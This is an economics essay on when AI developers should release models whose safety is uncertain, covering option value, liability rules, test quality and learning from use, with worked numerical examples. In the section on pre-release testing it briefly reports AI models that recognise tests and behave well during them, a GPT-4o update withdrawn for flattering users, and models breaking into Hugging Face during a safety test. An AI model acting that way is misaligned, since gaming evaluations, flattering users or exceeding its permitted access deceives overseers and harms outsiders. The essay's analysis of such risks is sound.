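# When firms release AI products before their safety is known: private incentives and the social value of waiting

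## What does a firm gain, and what does society gain, from waiting to release a product?

Release timing is a firm's choice of when to make a new product available to outside users while its safety is still uncertain. Economists treat this as a problem of investment under uncertainty, in which releasing early brings the benefits sooner but waiting leaves time to learn. The firm considers its profit and what it would have to pay if something went wrong. Society also counts what users gain and what everyone else loses, so the same delay can be worth much more to society than to the firm, or much less. Makers of medicines and driverless cars face this choice, as do AI developers, who have the added difficulty of only partly understanding how their own models work.

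Suppose a developer has just finished training an AI model. The developer has found nothing alarming in its tests so far, but has not yet properly checked whether the model could help someone break into a bank's computers, and those checks will take another three months. The developer can release the model today, or wait three months and release it if the checks go well.

Release, which many papers call deployment, means making the product available to outside users. Internal use by the developer's own engineers does not count as release. Safety information is anything that changes a reasonable estimate of whether, or how badly, the product will do harm. Both passed and failed tests count. Some safety information comes from testing before release, in the laboratory or on a small group of users (economists often say "beta testing"), and some appears only once the product is in wide use.

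Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, reduce the choice to a handful of quantities. With some of their letters changed, they are these:

- p is the chance that the product is unsafe.
- q is the chance that testing detects an unsafe product. A safe product never fails the test.
- A safe product earns the firm a profit of 1 in each period, and every other amount is a multiple of that profit.
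- C is the external benefit, meaning the gains to users and others that the firm does not collect as profit.
- D is the total harm that an unsafe product does.
- L is the firm's liability, the part of D that the firm has to pay for. The rest, D − L, is the external harm.

Liability moves money from the firm to its victims without reducing the harm, so society's total includes the harm, D, but not the liability, L. Once a rival enters the market, two more quantities matter: k, the share of customers who stay with the first firm to release, and r, the correlation between the two firms' risks.

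Choi and colleagues also assume that a release is reversible, meaning that the firm can withdraw the product and prevent further harm. In their model, an unsafe product does damage in the same period the firm introduces it, so withdrawal only prevents harm in later periods. This assumption fits fairly well for an AI model that runs on the developer's own servers, but not for one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) the developer has published, because nobody can recall the copies.

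### The option value of waiting

The option value of waiting is the gain from keeping a decision open until one knows more, compared with deciding now. The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, complained that studies of pollution treated uncertain damage as certain. They showed that in some important cases uncertainty itself lowers the net benefit of an activity with environmental costs, so an efficient policy would usually restrict the activity somewhat. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result from the case of a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. He showed that a planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average will cut down the forest too often, even if the planner is not averse to risk.

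Anthony Fisher later set out the reasoning in its barest form, in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). A planner can develop a tract of land or preserve it, now or in the next period, and development is permanent. At the start of the next period the planner learns how much the developed land and the wild land are really worth. If the planner has built already, the news is useless. If the planner has waited, the news lets the planner pick whichever use turns out better. A careless analyst misses this advantage by working out the average value of each use today and choosing the higher one. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself among them, did just that. The difference between the two calculations is the option value:

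option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

Here B₀ is the later benefit from preserved land, B₁ is the later benefit from developed land, and E is the average over all the possibilities. The first term is the average result when the planner chooses after hearing the news, and the second is the result when the planner chooses before hearing it. The first term is never smaller than the second, because a planner who has heard the news can always ignore it.

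Dixit and Pindyck applied the same logic to business investment. Their book, *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), stresses that a firm can rarely recover what it has spent on a factory or a new product, and that there is value in "waiting for better (but never complete) information". Fisher restates their basic example, a factory that makes one widget a year forever. In a version with invented numbers, the factory costs 100, the widget sells for 10 this year, and the interest rate is 10%. From next year the price will be either 15 or 5 permanently, with even chances. Building now brings in 110 on average, a net gain of 10, so the textbook rule is to build. But a firm that waits a year can build only if the price rises, for a net gain of 65. Since the chance of that is one half, waiting is worth half of 65, discounted by a year, or about 29.5. This is more than the 10 from building now,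 so the firm should wait even though building now would be profitable.

Dixit and Pindyck compare an opportunity to invest to a call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. A holder who uses the right today gives up the chance to see where the price goes before deciding. Environmental economists had defined option value differently, as the value of information to someone who has not yet committed. Fisher proved that the two concepts are formally the same. In both, the decision maker gains only by postponing the decision and learning something in the meantime.

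For the developer with the unfinished tests, the value of waiting depends on three conditions. First, new information must arrive during the delay. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis also lists the opportunity to learn as a necessary element, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If nobody runs a test during a three-month delay, the developer learns nothing from it. Second, the information must be able to change the decision. Third, the information must be something the developer would learn too late if it released the model today. If the developer could spot a fault within minutes of release and withdraw the model before anyone was harmed, there would be little reason to hold it back.

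The early results also rest on assumptions that do not always suit AI. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assume information arrives over time whether or not anybody develops the land. Some faults in a product, however, are discovered only through use. The early papers also treat the choice as all-or-nothing. *Option Value and Flexibility* studies a more general case, in which someone acts, learns and acts again, and examines how the first action should change as the information becomes more precise. When the first action can vary in degree, the prospect of learning does not always call for more caution. A developer that can release to a thousand users before a million faces this more general case.

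### A worked example

This numerical example considers the AI developer's choice from society's side only. The external benefit C is 1, so a safe product is worth 2 to society (the profit of 1 plus C). An unsafe product costs 10, and p is 0.3. The developer has one chance to release, and we assume for now that waiting costs nothing.

| Choice | Calculation | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
| Release on present knowledge | 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 | −1.6 |
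| Never release | | 0 |
| Run a perfect test, release after a pass | 0.7 × 2 | 1.4 |
| Run a test with q = 0.8, release after a pass | 0.7 × 2 − 0.06 × 10 | 0.8 |

Without a test, society does best not to release the product, which yields 0. A perfect test would let society release the product in the seven cases in ten in which it is safe, which yields 1.4 on average. Fisher's formula takes the difference between these two yields, so the test is worth 1.4.

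The test with q = 0.8 misses one unsafe product in five. The chance that a product is unsafe and still passes is 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06, which takes 0.6 off the total. A pass lowers the chance that the product is unsafe from 30% to about 8%, according to the formula that Choi and colleagues use, p(1 − q)/(1 − pq).

Suppose the test were even worse and caught only half of the unsafe products. Release after a pass would then be worth 1.4 − 1.5, or −0.1. Society would refuse the product whether it passed or failed, so the test could not change the decision and would be worth nothing. With these numbers, a test has to catch a little over 53% of unsafe products before it has any value.

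Testing before release can be worthwhile even when a product is probably safe. At p = 0.1, release on present knowledge is worth 0.8, and anyone following the textbook rule would go ahead. Testing first with q = 0.8 would double that value to 1.6. Even the poor test that finds half the faults helps here, because a failure would stop a release that would otherwise have gone ahead. A perfect test adds the most value, about 1.67, when p is one in six, the point at which release and no release are worth the same. At p = 0.01 it adds only 0.1 to a product already worth 1.88. In practice, users also go without the product during a delay, and if that lost a tenth of the value of the p = 0.01 product, society would be worse off than with immediate release.

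### Why firms wait of their own accord

Testing benefits the firm as well as society. If a firm would otherwise have released the product, a test saves it an average of pqL in liability by catching unsafe products. If the firm in the example is liable for 2 of the 10 in harm, the test with q = 0.8 saves it 0.48. The test prevents five times as much harm to society as a whole, 2.4, but 0.48 is still large enough relative to a profit of 1 that a sensible firm would not ignore it.

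Customers who have had a bad experience with one product may not buy the next, so the risk of losing their trust gives the firm a reason to be careful, much as liability does. Repairs are also usually cheaper before release. A fault found in the laboratory may require some retraining, while the same fault found three months after release can mean changing a product on which customers have built their own software.

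The risk of obsolescence is another reason to wait, which *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) analyses for companies deciding whether to install AI, rather than for the developers that sell it. A company that installs a system today incurs a cost it cannot recover, and its system may capture only a fraction of later improvements in the technology. A company that waits can see the better technology before deciding. If we ignore what a company learns from running the system, faster expected progress favours waiting whenever the probability that a later installation will be profitable is greater than the fraction of progress that today's system would capture. For example, if the probability is 80% and the fraction is 30%, expecting faster progress in next year's models is a reason to wait. The company could also run a small pilot that it can abandon, which is better than simply waiting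 if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs.

This argument applies only partly to developers. Tewari is a venture investor, and the paper is a theoretical model that includes no rivals. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can also quickly replace it with a better one, so it loses little progress by releasing early. The argument applies more strongly to products that are hard to update, such as software inside a machine the customer already owns.

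Firms have reasons to wait, but they may not wait for as long as would be best for society. A firm may release too soon if it pays for only a small part of the harm and collects most of the benefit. Choi and colleagues show that a firm can also wait too long, withholding a product that society would be better off having now, when it pays for most of the harm and users keep most of the benefit.

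## When does a single firm release sooner than society would want?

A firm without rivals may release too early or wait too long, depending on how its share of the harm compares with its share of the benefit. Choi and colleagues derive this from their opening one-firm model, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

### Release now or test first

The model has two periods. The product is either safe or unsafe, and at the start nobody knows which. A safe product earns a profit of 1 and creates an external benefit of C in every period it is on sale, while an unsafe product earns nothing.

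A firm that releases in the first period soon learns whether its product is safe. It keeps a safe product on sale through the second period and withdraws an unsafe one after it has done harm once. A firm that waits spends the first period testing, then releases the product in the second period unless the test has found it unsafe. The test is free, so waiting costs the firm only what a safe product would have earned in the first period. The firm can also drop the product and get nothing.

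Choi and colleagues need one more quantity, δ, the weight of the second period relative to the first. Discounting pushes δ below 1, while a second period that lasts longer than the first pushes it above 1. The average payoffs are then:

| Choice | Firm | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | (1 − p)(1 + δ) − pL | (1 − p)(1 + δ)(1 + C) − pD |
| Test first, release after a pass | δ[(1 − p) − p(1 − q)L] | δ[(1 − p)(1 + C) − p(1 − q)D] |
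| Never release | 0 | 0 |

The two columns have the same form, but society counts a benefit of 1 + C instead of the firm's profit of 1, and the whole harm D instead of L.

Take the product from the earlier worked example, with p = 0.3, C = 1, D = 10 and q = 0.8, and suppose the firm is liable for only 1 of the 10 in harm. The two periods count equally, so δ = 1.

| Choice | Firm | Society |
|---|---|---|
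| Release now | 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 | 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.2 |
| Test first, release after a pass | 0.7 × 1 − 0.06 × 1 = 0.64 | 0.7 × 2 − 0.06 × 10 = 0.8 |

The firm releases at once, since 1.1 is more than 0.64. For society, testing first is best, and immediate release is worse than no release.

The firm releases sooner than society would want because it bears half of the loss from waiting but receives only a tenth of the benefit. By waiting, it gives up one period of profit from a product that is probably safe, worth 0.7 on average, and avoids only pqL, or 0.24, in liability. Society gives up 1.4, because users also go without the product, but the test prevents pqD, or 2.4, in harm.

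### How risky the product must be before the firm tests it

Setting the payoff from release now equal to the payoff from testing first, and solving for p, gives the level of risk at which the firm changes its mind. The firm releases at once if

p < 1 / (1 + [1 − δ(1 − q)]L)

When the two periods count equally, the right-hand side is 1/(1 + qL), or about 0.56 in the example. The same steps for society give (1 + C)/(1 + C + qD), or 0.2. The firm is therefore willing to release an untested product with up to about a 56% chance of being unsafe, while society would want a test if that chance exceeded 20%.

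There is also an upper cut-off, above which even a product that has passed its test is not worth releasing. This cut-off is 1/(1 + (1 − q)L), or about 0.83, for the firm and (1 + C)/(1 + C + (1 − q)D), or 0.5, for society.

Between 0.2 and 0.5, then, the firm and society disagree about when to release most of the products one would worry about. Between 0.5 and 0.56 the disagreement is worse, because the firm immediately releases a product that society would reject even if it passed the test. Between 0.56 and 0.83 the firm does test, but if the product passes, the firm releases it even though society would still reject it. A firm that tests before release may therefore still have badly skewed incentives.

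In this example the firm will release even when it expects to lose money in the first period. At p = 0.55, its expected first-period profit is 0.45 and its expected liability is 0.55. It still releases because it can then keep selling a safe product and drop an unsafe one, which makes the second period worth another 0.45. Without a second period, the firm would stop releasing at p = 0.5.

### Why a weak test makes no difference

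With equal weights, a test that catches fewer than half of unsafe products is useless to both the firm and society, however risky the product is.

 

An immediate release earns two periods of profit and runs the full risk of harm once. A release after testing earns one period of profit and runs only the risk that the test misses. If the test catches 40% of the risk (q = 0.4), the firm that tests first gets half the profit and still runs 60% of the risk. Whenever the tested release is worth making, the immediate release is therefore worth more than twice as much. If the immediate release is not worth making, the tested one isn't either. The firm therefore has no reason to test first and can simply choose between releasing now and never releasing.

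This comparison does not depend on L, C or D, so the firm and society agree on which tests are too weak to be worthwhile. Choi and colleagues put the threshold at q = δ/(1 + δ), which is one half when δ = 1. The test may need to be better than that at a particular level of risk. For example, the product with p = 0.3 required 53%.

The threshold depends heavily on how harm builds up over time. If the second period counts three times as much as the first, the formula requires a test to catch 75% of unsafe products, because the model also gives second-period harm three times the weight. That weighting makes sense if an unsafe product does steady damage for as long as it is on sale. If the harm is instead a single event that is equally bad in either period, such as one large cyberattack, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + δ), and a test that catches just over 25% can be worth running. These two assumptions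 lead to very different advice for a developer weighing three months of tests against several years of sales.

### The liability that brings the firm into line

Suppose the firm's liability is

L = D/(1 + C)

If we set the firm's liability at this value and multiply each of its payoffs by 1 + C, we get society's corresponding payoff. The firm then ranks its choices as society does, so its cut-offs are the same. In the example, this liability is 10/2, or 5. Immediate release is then worth −0.1 to the firm and testing first is worth 0.4, half of society's −0.2 and 0.8.

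Choi and colleagues write the condition as (D − L)/L = C/1, where the left side is the harm that falls on others divided by what the firm pays, and the right side is the benefit that goes to others divided by what the firm earns. A firm that collects half of the benefit should therefore pay for half of the harm. The table shows how the firm in the example behaves at three levels of liability, with society's preference in the last row.

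| | Releases at once if p is below | Tests first if p is between | Never releases if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, L = 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 and 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Firm, L = 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Firm, L = 10 | 0.11 | 0.11 and 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Society | 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.50 | 0.50 |

The condition does not depend on p, the probability that the product is unsafe, or on q, the quality of the firm's tests. A court or regulator could therefore set the right liability without knowing either, though it would need to know how much harm an unsafe product does and what share of the benefit the firm collects. This works only if the firm can pay and judges the risk as society does. The condition also concerns only the timing of release, so meeting it does not ensure that victims are fully compensated. With L = 5, the victims of an unsafe product bear half of their losses unless somebody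 else compensates them.

### When the firm is too cautious

Making a firm pay for all the harm it does can make it too cautious. In the example, full liability means L = 10. Consider a product with p = 0.15, half as risky as the one above. Immediate release is worth 0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 10 = 0.2 to the firm, and testing first is worth 0.85 − 0.03 × 10 = 0.55, so the firm tests. Society would get 1.9 from immediate release but only 1.4 from testing first, so it loses 0.5 when the firm tests.

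The firm and society now put the same value, 1.2, on the harm that the test prevents. But the firm loses only 0.85 from the delay while society loses 1.7, because the firm collects only half of what a safe product is worth. Users would gladly have taken the risk, but the firm cannot charge them for everything they would gain.

Full liability can also keep a product off the market permanently. At p = 0.4, testing and then releasing after a pass is worth 0.4 to society but −0.2 to the firm, so the firm abandons the product. Outsiders would struggle to notice this error, since nobody is hurt and nobody knows what the product would have done for its users.

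Other economic models of AI release focus on firms that pay for too little of the harm they cause. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that the market adopts a new technology inefficiently when firms do not bear all the damage to society. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint without peer review, show that a single developer makes the right choices about testing and release if it pays for all the harm to others and agrees with society about the risks. The developer in their model is never too cautious.

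The two papers differ in who gets the benefit. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer charges each household the most it would pay. This leaves users with no surplus, so in effect C = 0 and the agreement condition becomes L = D. Their result is therefore the special case of Choi and colleagues' condition in which the firm collects the whole benefit. How much liability a firm should bear depends on whether real AI developers come close to collecting it all.

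Firms probably do not capture the full benefit of the AI products they release. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 1,900 American adults in March 2026, asking whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The average user would have needed $124.50. With about 115 million users, American consumers gain $172.3 billion a year, while the companies that sell the tools earn about $14.2 billion in consumer revenue worldwide.

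Users' gains are thus about 12 times revenue. If all revenue were profit, C would be about 12, and the right liability would be one thirteenth of the harm. In the example, that liability is about 0.77, so the firm with L = 1, which released much too early when C was 1, would now be slightly too cautious. It would start testing at p = 0.56, although immediate release would be best for society up to about p = 0.62.

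I would not lean on the figure of 12, though.

The answers are hypothetical, and a minority of enthusiasts accounts for much of the total, since the median user would have needed only $11.48. The revenue estimate relies on a July 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner and leaves out sales to businesses. Other errors understate users' gain relative to profit, because 12% of respondents refused even $500 and revenue is larger than profit. The survey also asked about losing every AI tool, whereas a firm that delays one new model leaves its users with the old one and with its rivals' products. Both the users' gain and the firm's profit from a single release are smaller than the totals, and the survey cannot show how the ratio between them changes.

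Older evidence also suggests that C is large. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the American economy after the Second World War kept about 2.2% of the total gains from their innovations, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. That share corresponds to a C of about 44. However, the estimate is an average over very different industries, so it is a poor guide to any particular product.

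A large C does not make early release safe when the possible harm is large enough. With C = 12 and a harm of 1,000 instead of 10, society would want a test once p exceeded about 1.6%, but a firm liable for only 1 would still release at once for any p up to 56%.

### Is an unsafe product sure to do harm?

Choi and colleagues assume that it is, but an AI model may fail only rarely. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may respond safely throughout a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

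Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million requests. A test of 100,000 requests has only about a 10% chance of catching it, so q is about 0.1, far below the one half required of a test in the basic model. Reaching q = 0.8 would take about 1.6 million requests. Jones and colleagues offer a way to avoid running such a large test. For each test request, they estimate the probability of a dangerous response, even if none occurs, and use the highest of these probabilities to forecast the risk over a larger number of requests. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. A method like this raises q without lengthening the wait.

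A firm also learns less from early release when harm is rare. If an unsafe product has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in each period, 99 in 100 unsafe products will cause no disaster in the first period and stay on sale. Average harm over the two periods is then nearly double what it would be if the firm could spot every unsafe product after the first period.

### What if nobody knows how large the harm would be?

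Choi and colleagues treat D as a known number, but the firm and society in their model care only about averages. A guaranteed harm of 10 and a 1% chance of a harm of 1,000 therefore count the same, as long as the firm's liability rises in proportion to the harm. The agreement condition then holds with averages in place of L and D. It would need to change if society were willing to pay extra to avoid the worst outcomes.

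In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the harm from an AI product is uncertain and can be very large, and the developer chooses how many people get the product in the first period. Releasing to more people makes the developer more likely to learn about the harm, but it also exposes more people to it. Without regulation, the developer considers only the harm it suffers itself. If it suffers as much as one household in a population of N households, it will release to everyone even when expected harm is up to N + 1 times the highest level society would accept. When both would start with a limited trial, the developer's trial is at least as large as the one society would choose.

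In their model, a developer may withdraw a product even after a trial pointed to little harm, if the developer is still too uncertain about the harm that remains.

### What if the firm cannot withdraw the product?

These numbers depend most on the assumption that the firm can withdraw an unsafe product. If it cannot, the product does harm in both periods. For the product with p = 0.3, immediate release is then worth −3.2 to society instead of −0.2, and 0.8 to the firm with L = 1 instead of 1.1. The firm still releases at once, because testing first is worth only 0.64 to it.

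When a release is irreversible, the cut-offs for immediate release fall from 0.56 to about 0.36 for the firm and from 0.2 to 0.1 for society. Weak tests also become useful, because the firm can no longer limit the damage after releasing early. Even a test that catches only a tenth of unsafe products becomes worth running at some levels of risk. The agreement condition does not change, since irreversibility affects the firm's and society's payoffs in the same way.

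*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares ways of releasing an AI model that could help both attackers and defenders. Because nobody can recall published weights, the basic case adds a one-time loss to every policy that makes the weights public. Shutting down a model kept on the developer's own servers may not stop the harm either, because a computer worm that someone wrote with the model's help will keep spreading.

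Commey also questions whether holding a model back prevents the harm. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group might steal the model, copy its abilities from its answers, or use a similar foreign one. In the illustrative basic case, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and ordinary defenders take about 1.43 years. After a year, immediate release would have given those attackers about 39% of the model's usefulness beyond what they could expect to have without it, and the defenders about 50%. Casual attackers, who have few other options, would gain almost all of it. The rates are assumptions rather than measurements, but they affect what belongs in D, which should include only the harm that waiting would have prevented.

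## Must a product be released to find out whether it is safe?

Waiting has value only if it produces new information, and some faults may never show up in a laboratory. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), the economist Joshua Gans argues against delay when harm appears only in real use, because release is then the safety test, and faster adoption reveals the harm sooner while a pause reveals nothing.

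Gans was responding to a March 2023 open letter in which AI researchers and executives asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a short summary of his paper, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess before a product reaches the market. Gans contrasts "lab learning", in which evidence of harm arrives over time whether or not anyone uses the product, with learning by use, in which evidence arrives only if people use it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* assumes lab learning.

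### A model in which release is the test

The model in the 2024 conference manuscript of Gans's paper has two periods and a single planner who acts for society. In each period, the planner chooses what share of potential users gets the product, from nobody to everybody. A full release brings a benefit of b per period. If the product is harmful, it also does damage of d, which is larger than b. p and δ mean the same as before.

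If an unsafe product is released to a share x of users in the first period, the planner has a chance x of learning that it is unsafe before the second. Releasing to everyone therefore shows for certain whether the product is safe, while the planner learns nothing without a release. If no bad news arrives in the first period, the chance that the product is unsafe falls from p to p(1 − x)/(1 − px). This is the formula for a laboratory test, with x in place of q.

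Suppose the planner can withdraw the product. A full release in the first period is then worth

b − pd + δ(1 − p)b

The first two terms are the average result of the first period. The last term is the second-period benefit, which society collects only if the product is safe. The total is positive if

p < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

A planner who could learn nothing would release only if p were below b/d, which is a stricter limit. Gans's first proposition is that a planner should sometimes release to everyone to gain information, even when they expect a loss in the first period.

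The manuscript prints the denominator as d − δb, which cannot be right, because it puts the limit on p above 100% when the two periods count equally and d is less than three times b. The manuscript's closing check has the same error. As printed, it reduces to b + d > 0, which is true of any positive numbers, whereas the corrected check reduces to d > b, which Gans has already assumed. The proposition still holds after the correction, but it covers fewer products.

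Choi and colleagues assume that an unsafe product brings no benefit to offset its harm, so in the terms used so far, b is 1 + C and d is D + 1 + C. The corrected limit then equals the one they derive for immediate release to be better for society than no release. With C = 1 and D = 10, the corrected limit is about 29% and the printed one is 40%. A product with a 35% chance of being unsafe would fall below the printed limit, although releasing it would leave society worse off by 0.9 on average.

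### How good must a laboratory test be?

Take the same product with p = 0.2 and two periods that count equally. One period on the market loses 0.4 on average, so a planner who expected to learn nothing would not release it. If society can withdraw the product after the first period when it proves harmful, releasing it now is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10, or 1.2. Testing first and releasing after a pass is worth 1.6 − 2(1 − q), where q is the probability that the test catches a harmful product. Testing first is better only if q exceeds 0.8, which is a high standard for any laboratory.

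If nobody can undo the release and the harm recurs, releasing the product now is worth −0.8. Never releasing it is therefore better, and testing it is better still if q exceeds 0.2.

Most real releases lie somewhere between these extremes. Let h be the share of second-period harm that still occurs, either because nobody has noticed the fault or because withdrawing the product does not stop the damage. Releasing now is then worth 1.2 − 2h. For h up to 0.6, testing first is better whenever q exceeds 0.8 − h. For example, if 30% of the harm would continue, testing first is better when the test catches more than half of unsafe products.

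### Gans's four cases

Gans compares how much of the product the planner would release in the first period with what the planner would release if no learning were possible. On present knowledge, an optimistic planner expects a net benefit from release, and a pessimistic planner expects a net loss.

| | Reversible release | Irreversible release |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by use | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
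| Laboratory learning | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

When release is reversible and people learn by use, each extra user raises the chance of finding a fault in time to act on it, so the planner releases the product faster. When learning happens in the laboratory, information arrives at the same rate however many people have the product, so the planner considers only whether the first period's benefits exceed its losses. Releasing the product with p = 0.2 during the laboratory work would add a loss of 0.4. The planner therefore waits, whereas it would release the same product early if people learned by use.

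An optimistic planner is more careful when a release can't be undone, because society has to live with whatever was released before any bad news arrives. A pessimistic planner would release nothing if there were nothing to learn from a release, but may accept a small permanent one to learn from it.

In this example, the manuscript's payoffs imply that a pessimist should make a partial release only when p is between about 17% and 19%. At p = 18%, the best choice is to start with about 46% of users, which is worth 0.21. At p = 20%, even the best partial release loses 0.08. Gans's second proposition would extend the range to 23%, but its proof does not compare a partial release with releasing nothing.

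### What tests before release miss

The less reliable testing is before release, the more weight learning by use deserves. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder. AI models now more often distinguish between a test and real use, and exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous capability could therefore go unnoticed until the model is in public use.

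Suppose a test would catch 90% of unsafe models, but a third of those it would have caught detect the test and behave well during it. The test then catches 60%. Adding a second test that also catches 60% would raise the total to 84% if the two were independent, but if it is the same kind of test and the same models detect both, the total stays at 60%.

When q is 0.6, testing the p = 0.2 product before release is worth 0.8, compared with 1.2 for releasing it early if the release is reversible and −0.8 if it is not. Weak tests are therefore a reason to release early only if the developer can withdraw the product.

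Some harms seem to appear only when real users have the product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged rash decisions. The company's own tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was off. Misuse is also hard to observe in a laboratory, because a tester can check whether a model can help with a cyberattack but cannot see who will use it for one. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies' security analyses have since found state-associated groups using AI tools in their operations.

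Releasing a product is a terrible way to find out whether it can cause the worst harms. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out, from their tests, that new models might meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released the models with extra safeguards. Evidence from use would have settled the question only after somebody had made serious progress towards a weapon.

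The quality of a test is also partly the developer's choice. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) found that high computing costs and the speed of development were making it harder for researchers to evaluate the most capable models, and some said they were getting far less time to study them. It would be odd to let a developer lower q by shortening the testing and then cite the low q as a reason to learn from its users instead.

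Testing can also cause harm, although Choi and colleagues assume it does not. In July 2026, during a safety test, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Outsiders were harmed even though OpenAI had not released the product that caused the damage. A developer that tests dangerous abilities needs to contain the test. If it can't, the payoff from waiting should also include some of the harm D.

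### The developers' version, and who pays for the lesson

OpenAI calls its own version of Gans's argument "iterative deployment". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that releasing gradually stronger systems gives people and institutions time to adapt, and gives the developer feedback it could not get alone. At a TED conference in April 2025, he said that developers learn to build safe systems by releasing them while the stakes are still relatively low.

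The argument depends mostly on the last condition. It supports releasing a weak system to prepare for a strong one, but not releasing the strong one to see what happens. Altman accepts this in his 2023 essay, where he acknowledges that the balance of risks could shift and that OpenAI would then change its approach to release.

Lessons from releasing one system also have to carry over to the next. OpenAI may learn little about a future system that runs a company's computers unsupervised from a fault it finds in today's chatbot. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this carry-over for safety research during a pause in development. In one of its cases, half of what researchers know still applies after each unit gain in capability, so an eighth still applies after three. The model also allows stronger systems to make safety research more productive, which can be a reason to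 do it later, but waiting means facing the earlier hazards without that research. If knowledge carries over fully and research is equally productive throughout, the best choice in the model is to do the research first.

Experience since 2023 gives the developers some support. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) judge in hindsight that the call for a pause was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued development had taught people a lot. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack. Even without the attack, the record would be weak evidence that the releases were wise. A product with a 20% chance of being unsafe turns out safe four times in five, but society would still have been right to test it first if a good enough test was available.

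The usual objection to iterative deployment is that users bear the risk of the test. The example with p = 0.2 shows how much this can matter, even when early release is best in total. Suppose the release is reversible, the laboratory test catches 60% of unsafe products, and the firm is liable for 1 of the 10 in harm.

| | Firm | Everyone else | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 1.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
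| Test first, release after a pass | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.8 |

Immediate release is better for society as a whole, but the firm's gain is larger than society's total gain because everyone else loses. Everyone else receives an external benefit of 1.6 on average and suffers an external harm of 1.8, so they would be better off if the firm never released the product, and slightly better off still if it tested first. If the firm were liable for 5 instead, it and everyone else would each gain 0.6 from immediate release. The objection is therefore strongest when the developer pays for little of the harm.

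A new chatbot can also harm people who never chose to use it, such as a bank customer whose account a criminal empties with the chatbot's help. The customer may not even find out that an AI model was involved, in which case nobody learns anything from the harm.

The argument for learning by use does not account for this last possibility. Gans's planner acts on bad news as soon as it arrives, and his paper leaves out firms. In practice, a developer sees most of the evidence about its own model and has reasons not to examine it closely. It also gains little from publishing what it finds. Gans notes a similar problem between countries, which can learn from adoption elsewhere and so may adopt too little themselves.

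### Can a developer take a release back?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, h is close to 1 for any harm that people can do with the copies. The developer may not benefit from what it learns either, because users of old copies don't have to install a safer version.

Once people depend on a model, it is harder to withdraw, even if the developer has kept it on its own servers. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected, some because they had grown attached to the older model, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. Businesses that have built software on a model have a more practical reason to resist losing it. Withdrawal therefore becomes more disruptive as evidence of harm accumulates. By the time the evidence is convincing, society may prefer to tolerate a fault it would have rejected at the start.

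Releasing a product also shows competitors that such a product works, and the developer cannot take back that knowledge by recalling it. OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model of comparable ability. Withdrawing o1 at that point would have left R1 in circulation, whether or not DeepSeek had copied anything.

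Harm may also appear only after a product is widely used. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) gives the example of Thomas Midgley, who invented both a lead additive for petrol and the chlorofluorocarbon refrigerant Freon. Both products were in wide use before people had learned enough from using them. Governments eventually banned both, after the lead had poisoned people and the chlorofluorocarbons had damaged the ozone layer.

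Reversibility depends partly on policy. Gans suggests changing institutions and infrastructure so that society can reverse its adoption of AI more easily. He also suggests public funding for alternative ways of building AI, because a regulator that discovers a serious fault in the dominant design can do little if nobody has developed another. In the example, each additional tenth of the harm that withdrawal could stop adds 0.2 to the value of early release. These measures therefore reduce the harm risked by learning from use, and should appeal to developers who favour that approach.

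### Releasing to a few people first

One compromise is to release a product to a small group and expand if nothing goes wrong. Gans recommends small-scale experiments of this kind with AI. Tewari studies companies that install AI and finds that staged experiments are better when a company can learn from a pilot, while installing the system now is better when it can learn only from full operation.

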